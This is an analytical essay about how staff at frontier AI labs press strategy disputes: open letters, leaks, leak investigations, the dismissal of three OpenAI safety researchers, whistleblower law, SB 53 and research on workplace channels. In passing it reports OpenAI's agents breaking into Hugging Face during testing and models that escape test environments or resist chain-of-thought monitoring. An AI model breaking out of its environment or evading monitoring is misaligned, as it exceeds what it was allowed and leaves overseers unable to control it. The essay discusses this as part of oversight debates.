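Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The word "pacing" came from Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni later wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Employees circulated the text inside OpenAI and Anthropic before publication, and it also went to staff at Google DeepMind, according to 杨's *OpenAI、Anthropic员工联署呼吁美国“控制AI发展速度*,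 a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

The organisers chose words that people with very different views could accept. They avoided "pause" and "shutdown", and did not say how bad the worst outcome might be. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought they had said about as much as they could without losing signers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, accused them of "softpedaling". For instance, he thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while some signers meant human extinction.

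The signers' comments support his point. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another colleague, who posts as Vie McCoy, signed but opposed any stop. All three signatures count equally, so the total is a good measure of support for preparing to slow down, but not of support for actually slowing down.

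On the first day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a list of 1,134 signers. Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324 by 2 August, and the count at OpenAI eventually reached 394. Mowshowitz reprinted Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each workforce that had signed by the first evening.

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
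| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough, because LinkedIn relies on people to keep their profiles up to date and Google as a whole employs far more than 10,219 people, so its true share was much lower. Anthropic's lead is still too large for counting errors to explain. Dario Amodei and several other founders had signed, so an Anthropic employee risked little by joining them and may have felt some pressure to. Meta had 62 signers on the first day, and they were endorsing a view that Mark Zuckerberg was attacking in public.

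About 24% of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous, a smaller share than in either of the year's big letters about military work. This fits a letter that employers liked, although people may also hide their names to avoid attention from strangers rather than managers.

### How the companies' leaders responded

Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, the day after the letter came out, Altman told reporters he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* had credited the non-profits with the letter and called the idea that the two companies were behind it a conspiracy theory. Altman's staff were evidently not working against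 him, though his account does not show that OpenAI started the letter.

Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and responsibly. Zuckerberg was openly hostile. The day Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed, Zuckerberg complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). Four days earlier, Nvidia had rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter in favour of open-weight models (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026), so OpenAI backed both letters within a week. A company can support publishing weaker models and limiting the pace of the strongest without contradicting itself, though every capable model it publishes makes a later slowdown harder to enforce.

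Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies were asking Washington for something they could do themselves. "They could just stop," he wrote. The signers answered that all the labs might be safer if they slowed down together, but a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. That is a good reason not to stop for years, but it applies less to a pause of a few weeks, as Altman showed when he paused some of OpenAI's training after the Hugging Face incident. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. The signers wanted an international effort because of this problem. Other critics suspected the big labs of using safety to keep out smaller competitors, but had no direct evidence of that motive.

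Two of the companies supported the letter, so it isn't evidence of whether staff can change a lab's strategy against its leaders' wishes. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge", meaning that people share a view and know that the others share it. This may make it easier for an OpenAI researcher who favours a deal with Anthropic to argue for one, because she can see that Anthropic's founders want it too.

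Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signers, went further in September. He wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then OpenAI had also released GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, which gave him reasons for concern that he didn't have when he signed the letter.

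## Leaks, company rules and dismissals

Unlike the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier", an employee whose message leaks doesn't choose what the public reads about her views. She may have written it quickly for colleagues who knew what she was replying to, and strangers may then read it as her considered opinion, or even as the company's.

### What a leak does to an argument

In June 2026 The New York Times published internal chats in which Anthropic's staff discussed US restrictions on the company's newest models. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traced the restrictions to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors. Within a week of launching Fable 5, Anthropic was in crisis talks with the Commerce Department over the suspension of that model and its sibling, Mythos 5. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan,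 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding that the government reverse the suspension.

Staff discussing this at work could assume that nearly everyone reading wanted the company to get its models back. The newspaper's readers included officials, customers and competitors with other aims. Suppose an engineer at a lab in this position writes that the government is right about one safeguard and wrong about the rest. Her colleagues can use the concession to improve the safeguard, but if a newspaper prints her message, an official can quote only the concession to the company's negotiators.

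Outsiders can also improve an argument, as when researchers began testing the claims in the "We have no moat" memo after someone posted it on Discord. But outsiders usually see only what the leaker copied, so a reader of leaked chats can't tell whether a colleague later corrected a message or whether most of the staff thought it was silly.

Leaders then have to answer in public, which can help staff who had been waiting for any answer. Tony Fadell came to Google's TGIF to defend Nest after a news site printed the memes about him. A public answer is usually more guarded, though, because investors and regulators will read it too.

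Leaks have a lasting effect, because people who write later expect strangers to quote them. At a Meta all-hands in January 2025, which also leaked, Mark Zuckerberg complained that everything he said leaked when he tried to be open. Meta had told staff that it would skip questions that might be unproductive if the answers got out. Employees can adapt too, by moving their frankest arguments from open channels to small private groups. New colleagues and anyone the group doesn't trust then miss those arguments.

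### Rules, closed doors and investigations

Google's community guidelines of August 2019 banned trolling and politics on internal boards. They also warned employees that outsiders could attribute their statements to Google regardless of their intent, and told them not to make false or misleading statements about its products or business. A cautious engineer who expects a chatbot to embarrass the company can't prove it before the launch, and may wonder whether a moderator will call the prediction misleading.

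Three months later Google dismissed four employees, accusing them of searching for and sharing documents they did not need for their jobs. Supporters said the real reason was that the four had organised protests. In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces US labour law, issued a complaint alleging that Google had unlawfully dismissed two workers, one of them from that group. Rules about access to information are hard to judge from outside because people who investigate a company's plans in order to oppose them often read documents from other teams, as do people who intend to leak.

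Companies can avoid some of these cases by letting fewer people see a plan. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". Staff working on one new model had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared office space. This makes leaks less likely and easier to trace, but it also excludes most of the company from the argument, including people who might have noticed a problem.

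In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. A spokesperson said leaking broke the rules no matter what the employee intended. Ignoring intent makes the policy simple to apply, but it treats an employee who exposes a bad decision the same way as one who sells a trade secret.

The companies have real reasons for these restrictions. US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a lab that ignores leaks could weaken its case if a competitor copies its methods. Labs also face a risk of spying. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that police had recently arrested a Saudi national, described as an OpenAI engineer, for allegedly bugging a room where executives met. Distraction, which Google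 emphasised in 2019, is a weaker reason for restricting arguments about strategy than arguments about elections, since staff are there to work on the company's products.

Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He later added that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him, rather than giving him a warning, because of a memo he had sent to the board about the company's poor security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

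### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three more employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before answering. Jasmine Wang co-led work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

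The three had been arguing about strategy as well as doing research. According to the Free Press Journal's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, they had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its systems' workings visible and open to outside scrutiny. Balesni was also trying to get several companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. Such an agreement could require OpenAI to give up a better-performing design.

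On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. Astra reportedly used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for the source. That month, its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

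EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), which also drew on the Journal, reports that some of the dismissed researchers had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, a non-profit that had worked with METR to test OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

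Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, even though they look suspicious and leave an investigator with less to check. Many people use them for ordinary privacy. Ilya Sutskever sent his 2023 memo about Sam Altman to OpenAI's own directors in a disappearing email.

### The allegations and the answers

The dismissals became public on 1 October, when OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The researchers published a letter about the case on 8 October, and OpenAI issued a fuller statement the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026), the company wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information".

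BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes more of the statement. OpenAI described "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several violations, but did not connect this to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

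OpenAI has not publicly said what each of them did. The reasons below come from the researchers themselves.

| Researcher | Reason given for the dismissal | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI told him orally and not in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation |
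| Jasmine Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and IT had not removed it when she asked. She clicked on a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | By his account, speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He was coordinating with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

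Wang's answer should be the easiest to check, because OpenAI presumably has her request to IT and a record of when she opened the message. Korbak's case depends on what the rules were at the time. If OpenAI was still writing them, as Korbak and colleagues maintain, he is less likely to have violated a clear policy, though an older rule may still have applied. Balesni's case is the hardest to judge. Executives could have supported his work with other companies without approving everything he told those companies, and he and OpenAI's security team may have had different views on which details were sensitive.

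All three deny that they shared confidential information with outsiders or gave The Information its story. They point out that the article undermined their efforts to persuade companies to limit designs that people can't monitor. That is a plausible reason not to leak the information, but another safety researcher might have seen publicity as a way to get such limits.

### The letter and the chilling effect

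The three addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, and to two advisory groups. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, to avoid developments that would make frontier models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked for the letter to be shared with colleagues, which would have let the whole company debate a complaint about three dismissals.

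OpenAI agreed with part of this. It said keeping models monitorable needed a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI, and that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. In November it announced agreements with four of them, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. OpenAI can still redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication.

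The letter's most serious claim was that the dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past". Wang put it more strongly on social media, warning that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be dismissed next. The three argued that if someone could be fired in October for conduct that was normal in September, everyone left at OpenAI had to guess what was allowed.

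Unclear rules can do a lot of damage even if the company wants to stop only a few disclosures. Suppose a lab's safety researchers have 1,000 conversations a month with outside experts, and the company would object to 50 of them. If the researchers know which 50, they can drop those and keep the other 950. If they can't tell and cancel half of their conversations at random, the company prevents about 25 that it objects to and loses about 475 that it would have allowed.

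Nobody has published evidence on how much OpenAI's staff have changed their behaviour. Current employees are best placed to describe any chilling effect, but they also have the most to lose by doing so. However, OpenAI employees gave money that summer to a group opposing their president's super PAC, and hundreds signed "Pacing the Frontier", without any known dismissals as a result. OpenAI seems far more tolerant of staff who publish opinions than of staff who pass on information, but an opinion about safety is of little use to an outside evaluator without the details of the system.

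Raising a concern inside the company isn't always a good substitute for leaking it. Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times report that members of Congress cited in a letter to Altman. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

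### What remains unresolved

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent that letter on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissing them, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They set a deadline of 13 November for answers to 11 sets of questions.

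Even the subject of the alleged disclosures is unclear. The Journal reported that they concerned the design of OpenAI's models, while Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information was about the architecture of the company's infrastructure. A researcher might need to discuss a model's design with an outside expert to explain why the model was hard to monitor. The need to describe the company's infrastructure is less obvious, although an evaluator investigating a break-in might have to.

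The letter also mentions a rumour about a board-level memo that one of the three had supposedly shared. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised this with them, so they had no chance to reply.

OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little. It can't describe a secret in detail without giving more of it away, and it may not want to discuss former employees in public. But it could say which policies they broke, and when those policies took effect, without revealing the secret. That would also make the rules clearer to the remaining staff. Until OpenAI does so, there isn't enough public evidence to say whether the dismissals were fair.

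### What the law protects

Based on what is publicly known, whistleblower law probably would not help the three researchers much. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), explained that California protects people who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company. It does not protect disclosures to private outsiders or the press, and he thought it probably shouldn't. He was writing before the researchers gave their side, and stressed that a lawful dismissal could still be wrong.

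Companies also can't use contracts to stop staff from reporting to regulators. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces US investment law. Five senators then asked Altman about employee agreements that might have discouraged staff from reporting risks, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

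The National Labor Relations Act of 1935, a federal labour law, protects private-sector employees who act together to improve their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. It covers two people who complain jointly about their hours, or one who speaks for several. It doesn't cover supervisors or managers, so it probably would not protect most of the directors and vice-presidents who signed Google's letter against classified military work.

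It is uncertain how far this protection extends to arguments about products. During a contract dispute, technicians at a North Carolina television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court upheld their dismissal in 1953 because they had disparaged the product without connecting it to their working conditions. In a 1978 case, *Eastex v. NLRB*, the court took a broader view of what workers may campaign about, including laws that affect employees elsewhere, but said that a campaign's connection to employees' interests could be too weak for the law to protect it.

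A Google engineer who complains with colleagues that AI-written code has doubled their reviewing work is clearly talking about working conditions. Colleagues who petition against selling Gemini to the Pentagon are closer to the technicians, since they object to what the company sells. Their case would be stronger if they also demanded that individuals be allowed to refuse military work, because that demand concerns their own jobs.

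Legal protection also depends on how staff protest. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. Some of them complained to the NLRB that Google had retaliated against protected activity, while Google said they had disrupted the workplace. Even a protest about pay can lose its protection if workers occupy an office. Under a 2019 NLRB decision, staff also have no general right to organise on the company's email system, and the same reasoning could apply to Slack.

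California law also bars employers from using the threat of dismissal to control their employees' political activity. This probably covers the OpenAI researchers who donated to opponents of the company's president, and perhaps people who signed a letter asking the government to act. The law would not let employees give confidential documents to a campaign.

### SB 53's anonymous route

SB 53, a California law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to set up an internal process that lets some employees report serious danger anonymously. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers.

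The process is open to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a researcher who tests whether a model could help make a biological weapon. An engineer who notices the same danger while working on a shopping feature probably could not use it, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected crime to the authorities.

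The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. After she submits her report, the company must update her every month on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

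She can also go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The company may not punish her for this if she has reasonable cause for her belief. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Korbak and Balesni's jobs probably qualified them for these protections, but METR and Greenblatt are not among the listed recipients for such reports.

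Unlike a Slack thread, this process obliges the company to reply. But colleagues can't see the report, add evidence or show that they agree, so it is a poor way to build support. An anonymous report may also reveal its writer. If only four people ran a test, a manager who reads about it can make a good guess at who wrote the report.

Most disputes over strategy fall outside SB 53 because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The risk must be that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Few complaints about political donations, share buybacks or open models involve a risk of this kind.

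| What employees do | Federal labour law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers jointly protest about the hours needed for a launch | Protects them | Doesn't apply |
| Engineers jointly ask their lab to refuse a military contract | Uncertain | Usually doesn't apply |
| An engineer argues on Slack that the lab should publish a model's weights | Very unlikely to protect her | Doesn't apply |
| A risk researcher tells the attorney general that a model could soon help someone make a biological weapon | Unlikely to apply, since she acts alone | Protects her if she has reasonable cause |
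| The same researcher tells an outside evaluator | Unlikely to apply | Doesn't protect her |

The definition also excludes some of the most serious arguments about strategy. A researcher may believe that competition between labs makes human extinction slightly more likely every month. If she is right, the expected harm is enormous, but she can't point to the specific danger the law requires. The employees who warned OpenAI about poor monitoring during tests came closer to meeting the definition, because they had identified a particular failure that could let a model escape.

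A complaint about strategy can become a legal one if the lab has violated its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow. Suppose a lab commits in its framework to outside testing before every major release, and its leaders skip the test to beat a competitor. A risk researcher could then report a violation of the law without showing that anyone was in danger. But the lab may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. If the leaders remove the commitment before they skip the test, the researcher can still object to the strategy but has no violation of the framework to report.

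## Which groups each channel favours

An employee who objects to a lab's strategy, but has no danger or violation to report under SB 53, has to use one of the informal channels. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing these channels inside an AI lab, but researchers have tested several of the channels' features separately, on a news site, in a garment factory and among office workers. The results suggest who should do well in each channel, and they can be roughly checked against the documented disputes.

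### Early votes

In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published an experiment on how visible votes affect later voters. Working with a news site similar to Reddit for five months, they randomly gave some comments an up-vote, gave others a down-vote and left the rest alone. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it if it had the fake up-vote, so if 50 readers in 1,000 would have up-voted it anyway, about 66 would do so. Comments with the fake up-vote ended with scores 25% higher on average than those left alone.

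A fake down-vote had no such lasting effect. It attracted more down-votes, but other readers corrected it with extra up-votes. The researchers found little evidence that the fake votes had simply drawn in more generous voters, and Taylor's 2013 *Science* paper on social influence bias concluded that changes of opinion explained at least part of the effect.

Early popularity can also decide which items win. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with zero downloads.

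In all eight worlds, the popular songs took a larger share of downloads than they did among people who chose independently. The same song could do well in one world and poorly in another. The best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the rest. Both effects were stronger when the site listed the most downloaded songs first than when it arranged the songs randomly and showed their download counts.

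Slack doesn't rank messages by reactions, so it resembles the random layout. Imitation should distort results more on Memegen, which resembles the ranked list. The effect should be greatest for reasonable but unremarkable objections, which might reach most of Google or disappear depending on a few votes in the first hour.

These experiments imply that early posters have an advantage, although neither tested timing. The first good joke about an announcement can collect votes before anyone has posted a rival. An engineer in London who is asleep when executives in California announce a plan would lose out, while one with ten friends ready to vote would gain. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, suggests how much those friends' votes could matter. The researchers reversed the popularity figures so that unpopular songs looked like hits, and for most songs the false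 popularity became real.

This evidence suggests that Google's 2024 plan to hide popularity figures on Memegen should make votes more independent. There is less support for its plan to remove down-votes, because readers of the news site corrected a stray one, though they might not have been able to correct a few hundred organised ones. Merging questions, as Google's Ask tool does, should also reduce the advantage of being first to ask a question.

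The OpenAI thread about Greg Brockman's donations fits the theory less well. The warning that researchers might leave drew only 24 "agree" reactions, so support didn't build much, but Brockman still replied in the thread. Leaders evidently may respond without a high count if they care who shares the concern.

### From strangers to colleagues

People who vote on news comments have little reason to care what other voters think of them, but Slack reactions show names, and the person reacting may have to work with the author next week. This could make imitation stronger, because agreeing with a popular colleague is pleasant, or weaker, because people think harder before putting their names to something.

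Colleagues also know more about the subject than visitors to the music site, who had never heard of the bands and so found the download count useful. An engineer who uses Jetski every day already knows whether it produces made-up figures and needs other people's opinions less. The news site's results partly fit this idea. Muchnik and colleagues found imitation in comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on IT or economics. Staff might therefore influence one another more in a dispute over a Pentagon contract than over a coding tool. Duncan Watts, who co-wrote the music study, told MIT News that it was unclear whether the bias towards positive votes was specific to the news site.

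*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence from real teams. The researchers recruited 16 people from three corporate teams and one activist group, had each group play a card game about how AI products might go wrong, and then interviewed all but one of the players about ordinary discussions at work. One woman described large company meetings where someone presents a new technology, many thumbs-up emojis appear and the chat fills with praise. She found it hard to raise an ethical objection then. A sample of 16 can't show how common this is, but her account suggests that visible enthusiasm affects colleagues too, and that it can stop critics from posting at all. The news site experiment could not detect such silence because it began with comments that people had already written.

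The 25% figure is not a good estimate for Memegen or Slack. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, partly because their participants could not discuss the songs. Lab employees do talk to each other, which is a reason to expect at least some imitation.

### Hiding names

Anonymity should help staff who would otherwise say nothing, and there may be many of them. In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance and consulting, 34 of whom had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Nine people mentioned disagreement with company policies or decisions, the category closest to a strategy dispute.

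| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Their own lack of experience or tenure | 32.5% |
| Fear that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |

An anonymous channel addresses most of these reasons for staying silent, but it doesn't help the quarter who thought speaking up was pointless. The sample was a small group of part-time business students, many of them young, so senior AI researchers may be bolder.

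Removing names may not be enough to get frightened people to speak. In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, González Torres, Boudreau and colleagues ran a survey experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer, asking workers whether their supervisors had harassed them. The survey covered 2,245 workers, according to VoxDev, which summarises research on developing countries. Leaving out which team a worker belonged to did not increase reports. "Hard garbling" did. In this method, the survey automatically records a random share of answers as complaints, whatever the worker says, so her supervisor can't tell whether a recorded complaint came from her. Reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% to almost 6%, and reports of threatening behaviour from 9.9% to about 14%.

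A lab could use the same method to count objections. Suppose it asks 1,000 employees whether they oppose a planned release, and the software records "yes" for a random 20% of them regardless of their answers. If p is the true share of opponents, the recorded share will be about 0.2 + 0.8p. A result of 28% would mean p is 10%, or about 100 people, though nobody could tell who they were. Leaders would learn how many people objected but not why. The gain might be smaller than in the factory, because opposing a release is usually less dangerous than accusing a supervisor of harassment.

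Anonymity protects critics but may reduce their influence. *The Effect of Anonymity in Upward Performance Evaluations* found that when employees volunteered negative feedback, managers changed their behaviour less if it was anonymous. Requiring feedback from everyone reduced this effect. This may be because managers can dismiss anonymous volunteers as a few malcontents, which is harder when the whole team has answered.

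The April 2026 letter from Google staff against classified military work fits this pattern. Many people signed it anonymously, and Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, though it might have done so even if everyone had given their names. "Pacing the Frontier" also had many anonymous signers, but Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, presumably because their leaders already agreed with it.

People who report serious wrongdoing often give their names. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) looked at 30 whistleblowers from several industries and found that only 13% reported anonymously and 43–57% suffered damage to their careers. The cases came from public lists of notable whistleblowers, which probably leave out many people who stayed anonymous.

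Staff sometimes stay silent for reasons unrelated to their managers. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) cites research that groups are more dishonest when they share a reward, and suggests that this reward could be a model's release or a rise in the company's value. An anonymous form would not remove this incentive, because employees would still gain from a higher share price.

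### Seniority in open threads

An open thread probably favours people who feel entitled to speak and don't fear the consequences. Widder and colleagues' interviews show how seniority and job role affect who feels this way. A woman without an engineering background said that if an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether the mistake was hers. A very senior participant joked about being willing to talk about anything, but might have been more cautious when younger. Another participant was glad during the game that "your boss isn't here".

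The teams also had unspoken limits on what counted as relevant. They could discuss how to build a product responsibly, but had much less room to ask whether the company should build it. One participant recalled a colleague who raised the climate effects of large language models with a large team. The team ignored the point because management had told it to use the models. This limit matters a lot in strategy disputes, which are usually about what to build. A junior employee who asks whether the company should build something risks looking naive, while a senior one may seem to be showing leadership.

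The OpenAI thread broadly fits the prediction. The named critics were technical staff, and the warning about losing researchers to Anthropic concerned the employees who would be hardest to replace. But reporters may quote researchers for the same reason executives listen to them, so recruiters and office staff may have written just as much without being quoted.

Seniority didn't help the Google employees who opposed classified work, although more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed their letter. Specialist skills don't guarantee protection either, since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

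For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software workers from more than 100 companies, of whom 123 reported ethical problems in their employers' software. About 61% of those 123 felt that their employers valued their opinions on such problems. Women were more likely than men to feel this way, and Black respondents more likely than white ones. These differences are the opposite of what one would expect if workplace discussion simply favoured the groups that dominate the industry.

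The sample may explain this. Its two largest groups were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so the researchers could not fully separate the effects of gender, race and country. Employers in those countries may have different habits. The respondents also described how they felt, and a manager can make people feel valued without changing a product. The survey is therefore weak evidence about AI labs, but it is a good reason not to assume that women or Black employees always feel less heard.

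Memegen may suit some of the people who stay out of threads. Widder and colleagues thought games were unlikely to change products directly but could help people find colleagues who shared their doubts. A joke on Memegen can also help a junior engineer find those colleagues, and she can vote for it without having to defend an argument in front of her manager.

### Time and fluency in long documents

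Long essays probably favour people who write well and have time to write. No experiment in these studies tests this, so the prediction relies on a more general account of workplace software. In 2012 Jeffrey Treem and Paul Leonardi identified what social media add to communication at work. Leonardi, Huysman and Steinfield (2013) explain two of these additions in *Enterprise Social Media*. Visibility means that colleagues can easily see messages between other people, and persistence means that the messages remain available afterwards. Lane and Leonardi (2023) count Slack among the tools with such social features in *Teams in the digital workplace*.

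Both properties help anyone who writes a good essay, because it can build her reputation as well as her case. She can also send a link to it instead of making the argument again. This can help people like the AI practitioners described in *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), who feel emotional and moral fatigue from repeatedly raising concerns about fairness, especially when they feel alone in doing so.

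Treem and Leonardi also listed editability, the chance to revise a message before others see it. Editability partly contradicts the prediction, because a slow writer or someone working in a second language may do better in a document than in a live meeting. Staff can also draft with an AI model's help, so fluency probably matters less in 2026 than it did in 2023. But if everyone can produce a polished essay, readers will have more essays to choose from and may choose by the author's name.

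In Joshua Saxe's account of Meta, a post's reach depended partly on its author's prestige. Dahlander and colleagues asked 38 managers in a large multinational company to score almost 50 ideas each from other employees, and hid the proposer's name, unit and location for half of them. The managers gave men's and women's ideas the same scores whether or not they could see who had proposed them. But they had to read every idea, while Meta's staff could scroll past a stranger's post, so prestige may affect who gets readers more than how readers judge the argument.

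The readership of Luke Sernau's "We have no moat" essay fits the prediction, but no leader is known to have acted on it. OpenAI's president at least answered the short warning in the company's thread.

### Access to directors

A confidential memo needs an author who knows which directors to approach and has their trust. Ilya Sutskever had both advantages in 2023 because he was a director himself. His memo relied heavily on what Mira Murati had told him. In *Not just hearsay and rumor*, Stubben, Burris and colleagues analysed more than two million reports made through internal systems at listed American companies, and found that managers were more likely to believe and act on second-hand reports than first-hand ones. OpenAI's directors may have done the same, although they also had their own reasons to distrust Sam Altman.

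Access to the board does not guarantee a good outcome for the writer. Sutskever's memo persuaded its readers, but he still lost his board seat. Leopold Aschenbrenner says his memo to the board contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI disputes.

A company can give ordinary employees some of this access by creating a formal procedure. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose staff can submit a "differing professional opinion", get a decision from a panel and appeal against it. An engineer can use this procedure without knowing a commissioner personally. But people in government have avoided such channels for fear of retaliation, even though most agencies forbid it.

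OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee report a possible violation through a Raising Concerns Policy and commits the company to investigating. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 25% for its speak-up culture because the framework didn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. Employees can also request a summary of a model's test results, except for some highly sensitive information. These summaries could help a junior critic as much as the complaints procedure does, because senior staff won't take her seriously without evidence.

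### Contractors and data workers

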